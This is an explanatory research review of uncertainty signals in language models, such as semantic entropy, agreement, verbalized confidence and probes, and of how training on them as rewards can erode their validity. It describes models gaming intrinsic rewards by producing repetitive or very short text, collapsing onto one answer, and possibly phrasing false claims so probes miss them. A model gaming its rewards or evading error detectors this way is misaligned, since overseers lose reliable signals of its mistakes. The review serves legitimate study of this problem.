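# Do Uncertainty Signals Still Work After a Model Has Been Trained on Them?

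## What are uncertainty signals, and how can training use them?

Language models, including those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picking a token, and repeating until the answer is complete. They sometimes produce false answers, which usually read just as fluently as true ones, so researchers have looked for numbers that tend to be high when an answer is wrong. An uncertainty signal is a number computed when the model answers and used to estimate how likely the answer is to be wrong. A product can then withhold doubtful answers, look them up, or pass them to a person.

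Developers increasingly train models on these signals too, for instance by rewarding answers that score low on uncertainty. This is appealing because many of the signals need no answer key. But researchers established the link between each signal and error on models that hadn't been trained on that signal, and the link may not hold after training. A signal's validity is how well it separates right from wrong answers, or matches the true frequency of right answers, on a given model. A model can become more accurate while its signal loses validity, so an accuracy score can't show whether the signal still works.

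### Token entropy

The most direct signal comes from the next-token probabilities. The entropy at each position in the answer is H = −Σ p ln p, summed over the probabilities p of the candidate tokens. It is zero if one token has all the probability, and 0.69 nats if two tokens have half each. (Nats are the unit for natural logarithms; some papers use base 2 and report bits.) Token entropy is the average of H over the answer's tokens. It should be higher when the model is more likely to be wrong, because a fact that appears often in the training text should push probability onto one continuation, while an obscure fact leaves the probability spread out.

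Token entropy also measures uncertainty about wording. A model may split its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris" without any uncertainty about the capital of France, as Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) adds that such measures are biased by the length of the answer. The relationship between these measures and correctness can even reverse. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) ran the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 weights with reasoning mode off and on. High answer log-probability, which is closely related to low token entropy, was associated with correct answers when reasoning was off and with errors when it was on.

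### Agreement and semantic entropy

Because a model picks tokens partly at random, it can answer the same question differently each time. Agreement is the share of its sampled answers to one prompt that match, so low agreement means high sample variance. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), which proposed sampling many answers and keeping the most common one, suggested treating low agreement as a sign of low confidence. The intuition is that when a model has little basis for an answer, what it says depends on chance. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib correctly answers KRAS G12C in one sample but answers KRAS G12D in another.

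Comparing free-form answers requires deciding which ones mean the same thing. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) proposed sampling several answers, grouping those with the same meaning, and computing the entropy over the groups instead of the wordings. The result is called semantic entropy. Two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other, given the question, and another language model usually judges this. The simplest version computes the entropy using only the number of answers in each group.

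Suppose a model, asked ten times when a town was founded, answers 1832 seven times, 1842 twice and 1823 once. Agreement is 0.7. Semantic entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23, or about 0.80 nats. Ten different answers would have given ln 10, about 2.30. Now suppose the town was founded in 1832 but the model answers 1842 all ten times. All the answers fall into one group with probability 1, so semantic entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0, the lowest possible value. Ten correct answers would get the same score.

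Farquhar and colleagues say that their method does not help with consistent errors like these. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, though, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 (the chance that a signal ranks a random wrong answer as more doubtful than a random right one), against 0.691 for entropy over wordings. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) isolated the consistent errors, the ones where all 15 samples matched the model's wrong answer. On those, semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.36 and 0.54, where 0.5 is guessing, against 0.82 to 0.92 on other errors. Selecting errors this way nearly guarantees that result. More worryingly, in two model families, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many consistent ones, or slightly more.

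Some of these errors are stable. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) describes graduate-level science questions on which everyone who ran the test got the same unanimous wrong answer. Reasoning seems to make such matches more likely. On the MATH-500 benchmark, Althoubi found that two wrong answers to the same problem matched 38% of the time with reasoning off and 51% with it on, and the rate rose in all ten such comparisons. The weights did not change, so training did not cause the increase. There were also fewer errors in total with reasoning on.

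*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why agreement should match accuracy in base models, which have only learned to predict text. Suppose that on the questions where a model puts 70% of its probability on one meaning, that meaning is right only 60% of the time. The model could predict its training text better by moving some probability off that meaning on just those questions, and long training should already have made such an easy improvement. The argument assumes that the model can predict, before the first token, how its own answers will spread across meanings. The paper fully proves one step of the argument and has weaker results for the others. In its experiments, base models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably calibrated. Models that reasoned step by step were not, and neither were models that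 had gone through instruction tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) is more encouraging. It found that agreement was well calibrated in instruction-tuned and reasoning models, based on 685,000 responses to science and mathematics questions from up to 20 models. The two results are hard to reconcile, though measurement may explain part of the difference. Müller and colleagues had models judge each multiple-choice option separately, and one of their main summaries is the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins, which can be high even when confidence is too high in every bin.

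### Cross-prompt disagreement

Cross-prompt disagreement is how often a model's answer changes when a question is reworded rather than repeated. The assumption is that a model that understands a problem well should give the same answer however it is phrased. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (Bao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) computes it from seven rewordings, including a reordered question, a dialogue and a Chinese translation. In one example, the correct option was E, and the seven versions produced E twice, A three times and no readable answer twice. Seven answers make 21 pairs, of which 4 match, so disagreement is 17/21, or 0.81.

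The model had answered the original wording correctly, so the signal can be very high even when the answer is right. In this case, it was high partly because unreadable outputs count as mismatches. The signal can only work on average. Across two sets of competition problems, disagreement had correlations of 0.56 and 0.53 with difficulty, compared with 0.26 and 0.24 for token entropy. Difficulty in that study is the share of other models that failed the problem, which is an indirect measure of the model's own errors.

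In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), the most common answer across paraphrases of a question accounted for about 95% of GPT-4.1's answers and 84% of those from Qwen-3 0.6B, a far smaller model. Rewording may add little to plain resampling, though. In *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) pooled answers to three rewordings of each question and computed their semantic entropy. With Llama3-8B, this raised AUROC from 0.828 to 0.840 on one set of trivia questions but lowered it from 0.766 to 0.751 on another. Grouping the answers better, without rewording the questions, raised AUROC to 0.870 and 0.801 respectively.

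### Verbalized confidence

The easiest method is to ask the model for the probability that its answer is right, which is called verbalized confidence. This number might track error because human writers hedge doubtful claims, and because the model's activations may carry information about its own reliability. But the model generates the number as text, so it may not match the probabilities the model used to generate the answer.

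*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small instruction-tuned models (3 to 9 billion parameters) state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage. Larger models vary. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 frontier models and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated. The phrasing of the request also matters. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), switching to an equivalent prompt moved between 4.0% and 9.1% of answers across a confidence threshold of 0.8.

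### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property, such as whether a claim is false, from a model's internal activations, the lists of numbers it computes while producing each token. In the simplest form, given in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026), the probe takes the activations h at one layer and position, multiplies them by fitted weights w, and converts the sum into a probability, σ(w·h). Researchers fit w on answers labelled right or wrong, without changing the language model.

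The argument for probes is that a model learning to predict text benefits from encoding whatever the text depends on, including whether claims are true. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, stress that this information can be present even when the model fails to put it into words. Results on consistent errors give the argument some support. Semantic entropy was no better than guessing on these errors, while Tan and colleagues' probes had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.86, or 0.69 to 0.79 when fitted on one question set and tested on another. However, *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that probes performed near random outside their training data. It's unclear what explains the gap, and a probe's score on unfamiliar questions deserves little trust until someone has tested the probe on questions of that kind.

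### Measuring validity

AUROC measures only how well a signal ranks answers. It is the fraction of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the signal puts more doubt on the wrong one, with ties counting half. Calibration measures whether the confidence values match accuracy, so 80% of the answers to which a model gives 80% confidence should be right. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by bin size. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and always giving 0.5 scores 0.25. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that its expected value is best when the reported confidence is the true probability.

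An example with ten answers shows how these differ. Suppose a model is more confident about five of the answers and gets four of those right, but gets only two right of the five it is less confident about. Only the stated numbers differ between the rows.

| Confidence on the two groups | AUROC | ECE | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.15 | 0.225 |
| 0.80 and 0.40 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.200 |
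| 0.99 and 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.385 | 0.386 |
| 0.60 and 0.60 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.240 |

Raising the confidences from 0.90 and 0.60 to 0.99 and 0.98 ruins the calibration but leaves the ranking unchanged. Giving every answer a confidence of 0.60 makes ECE perfect, because 0.60 is the overall accuracy, but the score then can't be used to distinguish one answer from another. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) warn of this second case in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*. It is a reason to distrust any claim of improved calibration reported without a ranking measure.

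A real case resembles the 0.99 and 0.98 row. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open geometry conjectures for which it rated its chance of resolving them at 50% or more. On the 87 that survived an audit, its average stated chance was 0.617, but it resolved only 9, or about 10%. ECE was 0.513 and the Brier score was 0.351, worse than always saying 0.5. AUROC was 0.714, so the stated chances were still of some use for deciding which problem to try first, though the AUROC estimate rests on only nine successes.

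ECE and the Brier score require probabilities, so they apply to entropies only after a conversion. Yu and colleagues convert a semantic entropy H into a confidence of e^(−H). In the example above, this turns 0.80 nats into a confidence of 0.45, while agreement on the same ten samples was 0.70, so at most one of the two can be calibrated. AUROC stays the same under any conversion that preserves the order.

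### The training methods

In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a reward function scores each one numerically, and a weight update makes high-scoring answers more probable. A common variant, group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to the same prompt and credits each one by comparing its reward with those of the rest of the group. If all the answers get the same reward, their rewards do not change the weights. An outcome-based reward depends on whether the answer was correct, for example 1 if it matches an answer key and 0 otherwise. An intrinsic reward uses only the model's own outputs or probabilities, without checking correctness.

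Developers often subtract a KL penalty from the reward to discourage the model from moving far from its starting point. The penalty is a weight β times the average, over the trained model's answers, of ln(new probability / starting probability). If the model in the earlier example starts with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and ends up always giving the first answer, the average is ln(1/0.7), about 0.36 nats. At β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.036, which is small next to a reward of 1, so it may not prevent such a change.

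In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies prompts with target answers, and training raises the probability of each target token without using a reward. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains directly on the pairs, while other methods first train a separate model to predict which answer people would prefer and use its score as a reward.

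### How a signal enters training

A developer can use a signal as all or part of the reward, for example by rewarding a model for agreeing with its own other samples or for low token entropy. Prasad and colleagues rewarded an open Google model, Gemma-3-12B-IT, for retracting or correcting doubtful claims. One factor in the reward was a probe's estimate of how good the fix was. They read the probe from a frozen copy of the original model rather than from the model being trained, which greatly affects what training can do to the probe.

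A signal can also be added as a penalty to the loss, the quantity that training directly lowers. The signal must then be a smooth function of the weights, so this works for token entropy and probe scores but not for counts of sampled answers. A penalty also guides training more precisely than a reward, which provides one number per finished answer. For example, a penalty on a probe's output gives the exact direction in which to move the activations to lower the probe's uncertainty score.

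Preference training can use the signal to choose the preferred answers. Researchers sample several answers to a prompt, label the least uncertain one "preferred" and the most uncertain one "rejected", and train the model on the pair. The signal does not appear in the loss formula, but training still moves the weights towards answers that the signal marks as less uncertain.

Finally, the model can learn to report the signal. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* trained a model to state a confidence that matches the agreement among its own samples. Other papers use the correctness of the answer as the target instead, usually through a proper scoring rule.

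For all of these uses, it matters a great deal whether training uses an answer key. Rewarding a model only for agreement among its answers treats ten identical wrong answers the same as ten right ones. Yu and colleagues instead reward correct answers for agreeing with the other samples and wrong answers for disagreeing with them, which requires knowing which answers are correct.

### How a signal can fail after training

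The signal may saturate at one value. If a model gives the same answer all ten times it is asked each question, semantic entropy is zero everywhere and AUROC is 0.5. Rewarding agreement pushes models toward this. Müller and colleagues found a similar pattern in token probabilities, where many instruction-tuned models put nearly all their probability on one multiple-choice option, whatever the question. Their comparison is observational, so it does not prove that tuning was the cause. They also note that later rescaling cannot help, because a constant signal cannot rank answers. A histogram of the signal is enough to detect this failure, with no answer key needed.

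The model's text may also change so that errors no longer trigger the signal. For example, a model might learn to answer hard questions with "historians hold several views on this". Ten samples would then fall into one group and semantic entropy would be zero, though the model has learned nothing about the question. If the signal is a probe, the model might learn to phrase false claims the way it used to phrase true ones. The signal would still vary from question to question and still work on old transcripts, so only checking new answers for correctness would expose the problem.

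A further weakness of a probe is that its weights w are fixed. If training moves the information about truth to a different direction in the activations, w·h measures something else. A researcher can test for this by fitting a new probe on the trained model. If the new probe separates right from wrong answers and the old one does not, the information is still there, but in a direction the old probe does not measure. Prasad and colleagues run their original probes on the trained model and assume that the shift is small because both models share a starting point.

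## What happens when a model is rewarded for agreeing with itself or being confident?

The most direct way to train on an uncertainty signal is to use it as the whole reward. The model answers questions without an answer key, and training makes its low-uncertainty answers more likely. Accuracy often rises, sometimes sharply. But the model also agrees with itself more often, on wrong answers as well as right ones, which makes it harder to use agreement to find errors.

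### The reward formulas

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known method, test-time reinforcement learning. The model answers each question many times (64 in the main experiments), and the most common final answer is treated as the correct one. Each response gets a reward of 1 if its final answer matches and 0 if it doesn't. "Test-time" means that the model trains on the test questions, without their correct answers.

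*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compares this reward with several others. In the table, G is the number of samples per question, T is the number of tokens in the response, p_t is the probability of the token the model picked at position t, and H_t is the entropy at that position.

| Reward | Value for one sampled response |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 if its final answer is the most common among the G samples, otherwise 0 |
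| Semantic clusters | (number of samples with the same meaning) / G |
| Self-certainty | average over positions of KL(uniform ‖ next-token probabilities) |
| Token entropy | −(H_1 + … + H_T) / T |
| Average log-probability | (ln p_1 + … + ln p_T) / T |
| Sequence probability | p_1 × p_2 × … × p_T |

A method called EMPO uses the semantic-cluster reward. In the earlier example, seven of ten samples dated a town's founding to 1832, two to 1842 and one to 1823. EMPO gives these answers rewards of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, while a majority vote gives them 1, 0 and 0.

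Self-certainty measures how far the next-token probabilities are from uniform. For a vocabulary of V tokens, it equals −ln V minus the average of ln π(v) over all tokens v, where π(v) is the probability of v. Every token counts equally in that average, so the value depends mostly on how close to zero the probabilities are for the thousands of tokens the model would almost never pick.

### One question under majority-vote training

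Let p be the probability that the model gives the majority answer to a question. He and colleagues consider a training step that finds the best trade-off between reward and closeness to the model as it was before the step, with β as the weight on the KL penalty. The solution has a known form. The new probability of each response is its old probability times e^(r/β), where r is its reward, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Since r is 1 for the majority answer and 0 for everything else,

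p_new = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

In other words, a full step multiplies the odds p/(1 − p) by e^(1/β).

Suppose the majority answer is wrong and has 40% of the probability, the correct answer has 30%, and another wrong answer has the remaining 30%. With β = 1, each training step multiplies the odds of the majority answer by 2.72. The first step raises the odds from 0.67 to 1.81, which is a probability of 64%, and two more steps raise the probability to 83% and then 93%. Meanwhile, the correct answer falls from 30% to 18%, 8% and 3.5%. Over the three steps, the chance that a group of eight samples contains the correct answer falls from 94% to about 25%, and training can't reinforce an answer that the model never samples. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this failure the "correct-answer extinction window".

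EMPO's reward changes the model more slowly at first. The wrong majority answer gets a reward of 0.4 and each of the other answers gets 0.3, so the first step only raises the majority's share from 40% to 42%. As that share grows, the gap in reward widens and the share rises faster.

The KL penalty does not stop this in the derivation because He and colleagues measure it from the latest model, so the reference point moves during training. A penalty measured from the original model would hold the majority answer at 64% in the example, because β = 1 is a heavy penalty. When He and colleagues tried a KL penalty in practice, they used β = 0.005, which makes the multiplier on the odds e^200. The penalty delayed the decline in accuracy by about 40 steps.

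The derivation also shows that each full step adds 1/β to the log-odds of the most common answer on every question, so agreement rises but the order of the questions stays the same. Suppose the most common answer is correct on one question, with 80% agreement, and wrong on another, with 40%. After three steps at β = 1, agreement is 98.8% on the first and 93.0% on the second. Agreement now greatly overstates the chance of being right on the second question, but the exact probabilities still rank the two correctly.

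Developers, however, see only a handful of samples rather than the exact probabilities. After six steps the two questions are at 99.94% and 99.6%, and ten samples will all match 99.4% of the time on the first question and 96.4% of the time on the second. The two questions nearly always tie, so the AUROC is about 0.515. Once every question reaches full agreement, the signal has saturated. Its AUROC is then exactly 0.5, and drawing more samples can't help.

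### What the convergence theorem establishes

He et al. extend the one-step result to a theorem that the share of the initial majority answer converges to 1, with the remaining gap shrinking by a factor of e^(−1/β) per step. They assume that the majority answer never changes and that its share rises at every step.

The second assumption is too weak. A share that goes 0.40, 0.45, 0.475, 0.4875 and so on rises forever and never reaches 0.5. The proof in the appendix actually relies on a stronger condition, which is that every update covers at least a fixed fraction η_min of the distance to the full step. Write α for e^(1/β) and η for the fraction that a given update covers. The gap 1 − p then shrinks at each update by the factor

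1 − η(α − 1)p / (1 + (α − 1)p).

To show that this factor stays below 1, the proof bounds it above by 1 − η_min(α − 1)/α. That bound can fail. If η equals η_min, the factor is larger than this value and only approaches it as p approaches 1. The proof is easy to fix because p never falls below its starting value. Substituting that starting value for p and η_min for η in the factor gives an upper bound that is below 1 and holds throughout, so the share does converge geometrically to 1.

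In the example above, the gap shrinks more slowly than the stated rate. With full steps, it shrinks by factors of 0.59, 0.47 and 0.41, and only later approaches e^(−1) = 0.37. With partial steps, it never shrinks that fast. The theorem also gives a formula for the final model, in which responses that reach the majority answer keep their original proportions relative to one another. The proof covers only their total share, so it doesn't establish which reasoning or wording survives.

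He and colleagues trained on each of four MATH-500 problems with 1,024 samples per step. The majority answer never changed, and its share rose from 7–15% to at least 98.5% within 50 steps. Their ordinary training uses eight samples, so the majority answer can easily differ from the model's most probable one. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates this sampling error from the error that occurs when the most probable answer is wrong. More samples reduce only the sampling error. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) explains that measuring how often the most probable answer is wrong requires labels.

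Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, prove a related result without assuming a stable majority. They study idealized training on a single question, with exact gradients and a reward equal to the probability that another sample gives the same answer. Even with a weak pull toward giving every answer equal probability, the model almost always settles on the answer that was most probable at the start. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (2026) offers a way to predict, before training, for which questions the final answer is not yet settled.

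For the other rewards, He and colleagues claim in their abstract that all intrinsic methods sharpen the model's initial distribution, but their appendix offers only a proof sketch, which leaves out self-certainty. The sketch also assumes that more probable responses earn higher rewards, which isn't always true when rewards average over tokens. A ten-token response with a probability of 0.8 per token has a total probability of 0.11, while a 1,000-token response at 0.99 per token has a total probability of 0.00004. Yet the longer response earns the higher average log-probability. Averaging therefore favors long runs of predictable text, which is roughly what the experiments found.

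### The early gains in accuracy

These rewards can greatly improve accuracy. With majority-vote training, Zuo and colleagues raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, from 12.9% to 40.2% on the AIME 2024 competition problems. Its average over four benchmarks rose from 31.1% to 54.9%. Training on one benchmark also improved accuracy on the others. However, the model's accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. On MATH-500, the model was almost as accurate as when Zuo and colleagues trained it with the real answers.

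Surprisingly, this works on AIME even though the majority answer was correct on only 37% of the problems at the start. Zuo and colleagues point out that 92% of the individual rewards were still correct. A wrong answer that differs from a wrong majority answer correctly earns 0, and this happened very often because the untrained model's wrong answers were so scattered.

This measure of reward accuracy can be high, though, even when every positive reward goes to a wrong answer. Suppose that 64 samples contain a wrong majority answer ten times, the correct answer three times, and 51 scattered wrong answers. The scattered answers correctly receive zero reward, so reward accuracy is about 80%, but only the wrong majority answer is rewarded. As training concentrates the samples on that answer, fewer samples correctly receive zero. When all 64 samples give it, reward accuracy on the question is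 0%.

Sharpening alone can't explain the size of the gains. If training only made the model more likely to give its initial majority answer to each question, accuracy could never exceed that of the initial majority vote. He and colleagues found that a majority vote over 1,024 samples from the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right 50.8% of the time, while single answers from the trained model were right 68.1% of the time. (They label the benchmark AIME 2024, but the trained model's score matches Zuo and colleagues' result on AMC, an easier competition.) Training on some questions must therefore have changed the model's answers to others, an effect left out of a theory that treats each question separately.

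Part of the gain probably came from learning to finish answers properly rather than from better mathematics. Zuo and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each difficulty level of MATH-500 separately. Before training, the model oddly scored lower on the easiest problems (25.9%) than on those of middle difficulty (36.3%). Its responses to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, against a limit of 3,072. After training, they averaged 624 tokens, and accuracy on those problems rose to 71.2%. Apparently, the untrained model had been rambling and often failed to finish with a readable answer.

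Zuo and colleagues measured accuracy, along with training statistics such as entropy and the share of answers that matched the majority. They did not test whether agreement still separated right answers from wrong ones after training.

### The later decline

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 math problems. At first, majority-vote training matched or beat training with the real answers on three competition benchmarks. Later, accuracy on the benchmarks fell while the majority-vote reward kept rising.

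He and colleagues varied the sampling temperature, the batch size for updates, the KL penalty and the number of samples per question. Some settings made training collapse much sooner. It collapsed within 20 steps with the smallest update batches, and within 180 steps with 32 samples per question instead of eight. More samples make the vote more reliable, but they also make the model concentrate on the winning answer faster. Even when they combined the most stable settings, training collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data.

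The five rewards they tested failed in different ways:

- Majority vote and self-certainty declined gradually.
- Sequence probability produced very short responses, because each extra token multiplies the reward by a number below 1.
- Token entropy and average log-probability produced repetitive text, which is easy to predict and so keeps the average uncertainty low.

He and colleagues describe the rise and fall as universal, but their appendix includes exceptions. Self-certainty stayed stable at every number of samples they tried, though it didn't improve much. The starting model also matters. Under majority-vote training, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model failed by step 40, while a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model already trained on a reasoning model's outputs kept its reward accuracy above 80% throughout the run.

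Sharpening toward the initial majority doesn't fully explain the decline, just as it didn't explain the gains. If it did, accuracy would level off at that of the initial vote. In one extreme test, He and colleagues computed the votes once for 1,024 problems, then made 1,024 updates using fixed rewards based on those votes. Agreement with the votes reached 100%, but accuracy on all three benchmarks fell to zero.

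An experiment by Hwang and Hwang suggests how that can happen. They trained a small Qwen model to answer 64 ten-option questions with a single letter, rewarding it for agreeing with itself. In most of the runs that collapsed, the model came to give the same letter for every question. Accuracy was 12% in runs with the majority-vote reward, about what guessing would give. Always giving the same letter earns the maximum reward, but the model then agrees with itself whatever the question is, so its agreement doesn't indicate whether an answer is right.

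For the certainty rewards, He and colleagues measured something close to validity, the correlation during training between a response's reward and its correctness. For three of the rewards, this correlation was higher at a higher sampling temperature. They did not report AUROC or calibration, so their results show when the reward stops favoring correct answers, but not how well a developer could still use it to flag errors.

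### Single questions, small datasets and unseen problems

He and colleagues tested whether training corrects errors or entrenches them. They trained a model on 25 randomly chosen MATH-500 problems, one at a time, with average log-probability as the reward. They then checked the answer the model gives when it always picks the most probable token. Two answers changed from wrong to right, and one changed from right to wrong. On the other 22 problems, training made the model more confident in the answer it already had.

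Both corrections occurred on questions where the highest-reward sample was usually right, even though the model's default answer was wrong. So the reward can fix an error if the more confident samples for that question are already more likely to be correct.

He and colleagues then trained separately on each of six problems for which the highest-reward sample was mostly wrong, and tested on two problems outside that set. The answers to both went from wrong to right. The result is striking, but two problems are very few, and these were favorable cases because they were the same two whose answers had become correct in the single-problem runs.

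Better evidence comes from the experiments on dataset size. Every run lasted 600 training steps, and accuracy stayed stable with subsets of 32 or 128 problems but declined with 512 or more. He and colleagues tried three random seeds at 32 and 512 problems, and the result held for all of them. Training on the 40 problems of AMC 2023, as a developer would at test time, improved accuracy on those problems and on AIME 2024 without a later fall. He and colleagues think that a small set changes the model only locally. After 600 steps on 32 problems, the model's KL divergence from the original was 0.057, and with 512 problems it was about twice that.

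They chose 32 problems on which a vote of 64 samples had picked a wrong answer with more than 40% support. After 100 training steps, the majority answer was wrong on all 32, but accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still improved.

Small-scale training looks safe by He and colleagues' definition of "collapse", a loss of accuracy or of correct rewards, but not by Hwang and Hwang's, which is the concentration of samples on one answer. The runs on 32 problems avoided the first kind of collapse but underwent the second, as agreement rose toward 100%. On the deliberately difficult set, a developer who relied on agreement would have seen near-certainty on 32 wrong answers. He and colleagues reported only accuracy on the benchmark questions, where it improved, so whether agreement still worked there is unknown.

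### A bonus for rare answers

If concentration is the problem, an obvious remedy is to reward variety. DARE, from *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), adds a bonus to the reward when an answer is rare. Developers have mostly set the size of such bonuses by trial and error, but Hwang and Hwang worked out how large the bonus must be.

Suppose an answer that appears N times among G samples earns a bonus of −c·ln(N/G). When a model is close to collapse, G − 1 samples give the leading answer and one gives a different answer. The reward from the vote is 1 higher for the leading answer, while the bonus is higher for the other answer by c·ln G − c·ln(G/(G − 1)) = c·ln(G − 1). If c exceeds 1/ln(G − 1), the less common answer earns more in total and the model moves away from collapse. For groups of eight, this threshold is 1/ln 7, or about 0.514.

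The threshold depends on whether the developer adds the bonus before or after GRPO divides the differences in reward within each group by their standard deviation. Adding it before leaves the threshold unchanged, because the division scales the bonus and the vote together. If the developer adds it afterwards, the division scales only the vote. With one dissenting sample among eight, the standard deviation of the votes is √7/8, or 0.33, so the vote's advantage grows from 1 to about 3.0, and the bonus's coefficient must be 1.55 to overcome it. A somewhat lower coefficient, about 1.38, is enough for a model whose answers are still spread out.

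Hwang and Hwang tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with 128 MATH-500 problems, chosen so that about half of the initial majority answers were wrong. They counted a problem as collapsed if one answer made up at least 95% of the samples. After 200 steps without a bonus, between 66% and 79% of the problems they counted had collapsed, depending on the random seed. With a bonus of c = 0.6 added before the division, at most 2% had collapsed in all six seeds, compared with 62% to 77% when the same bonus was added after the division. In further runs, one threshold fell between 0.45 and 0.6 and the other between 1.2 and 1.8, in line with the predictions.

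Preventing collapse had a cost:

| | Before training | No bonus | Bonus of 0.6 before division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average agreement | 40% | 94% | 62% |
| Majority answer correct | 54% | 50% | 52% |
| Single sample correct | 35% | 48% | 37% |
| At least one of 32 samples correct | 82% | 56% | 71% |

Calibration got worse in the run without a bonus. Agreement more than doubled while the majority answer became slightly less accurate, leaving a gap of about 44 percentage points between agreement and accuracy. The bonus reduced the gap to about 10 points. Both gaps are rough because Hwang and Hwang averaged agreement over only the problems that didn't start near full agreement, but averaged accuracy over all 128.

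Agreement can fail to identify errors even when the average gap is smaller. If every question had an agreement of 62%, right and wrong answers would have the same agreement, just as they do at 100%. Hwang and Hwang's theory suggests that this could happen. In their model of a single question, a bonus just above the threshold brings the leading answer to a stable share below 100%. That share depends on quantities such as the coefficient and the group size, not on whether the answer is correct. They also prove that any term that treats all answers alike preserves the order of the answers' probabilities, so it can't correct a wrong majority. Real training stops before every question settles, so some useful variation may remain. Hwang and Hwang did not measure the AUROC of agreement, so their results don't show whether the bonus preserves it as an error signal.

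The bonus does preserve correct answers among the model's samples, where another method can find them. When a separate model picked the best of 32 samples, accuracy was 57% with the bonus and 53% without it, compared with 60% before any of this training. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead fixes the vote itself, using external tools to check answers, which can overturn a popular wrong one. The tools bring in evidence from outside the model, so the reward is no longer purely intrinsic.

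### A direct measurement of validity

In *TTCL*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured both accuracy and validity after training on agreement, though the signal they tested was the model's stated confidence. In each response, the model gives an answer and a confidence. Training rewards the answer if it matches the majority, and uses the Brier score to reward the confidence for being close to a target.

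They compared two targets. One is the majority vote itself, so the confidence should be 1 for the majority answer and 0 for any other. The other is the share of samples that gave the answer, so an answer with 40% support should get a confidence of 0.4. The results for Qwen3-4B were:

| Questions | Measure | Untrained | Vote as target | Share as target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC | Accuracy | 59.4% | 74.4% | 77.8% |
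| | AUROC | 0.703 | 0.698 | 0.910 |
| | ECE | 0.383 | 0.158 | 0.091 |
| AIME 2024 | Accuracy | 20.4% | 26.7% | 28.3% |
| | AUROC | 0.652 | 0.574 | 0.856 |
| | ECE | 0.739 | 0.595 | 0.065 |
| Natural Questions | Accuracy | 8.6% | 10.9% | 10.6% |
| | AUROC | 0.705 | 0.688 | 0.848 |
| | ECE | 0.859 | 0.836 | 0.155 |

With the vote as the target, accuracy rose and AUROC fell on all three sets, though the drop in AUROC was slight on two of them. For the larger Qwen3-8B, the vote target raised AUROC on the two mathematics sets but lowered it on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions.

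The good results with the share as the target depend on where the shares come from. Zhang and colleagues warn that if the shares came from the model being trained, growing agreement among its answers would raise the confidence targets, and the model could end up giving one wrong answer with a confidence near 1. They therefore store the untrained model's answer shares and, after each pass through the data, move them only 1% of the way toward the current model's shares. After 50 passes, the original shares would still make up about 61% of the target.

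So the model mostly learns to state how much its answers agreed before training changed them. That agreement was already informative. For example, *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (2025) reports that agreement tracks accuracy in models that were not trained on it. Zhang and colleagues also tested on the same questions they had used for training, so each question had its own stored shares. Their results support recording agreement before training starts. Zhang and colleagues did not report how well the trained model's own agreement separates right answers from wrong ones. Measuring this would require only a new set of samples and the answer key.

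## What happens when a model is trained to give the same answer to reworded questions?

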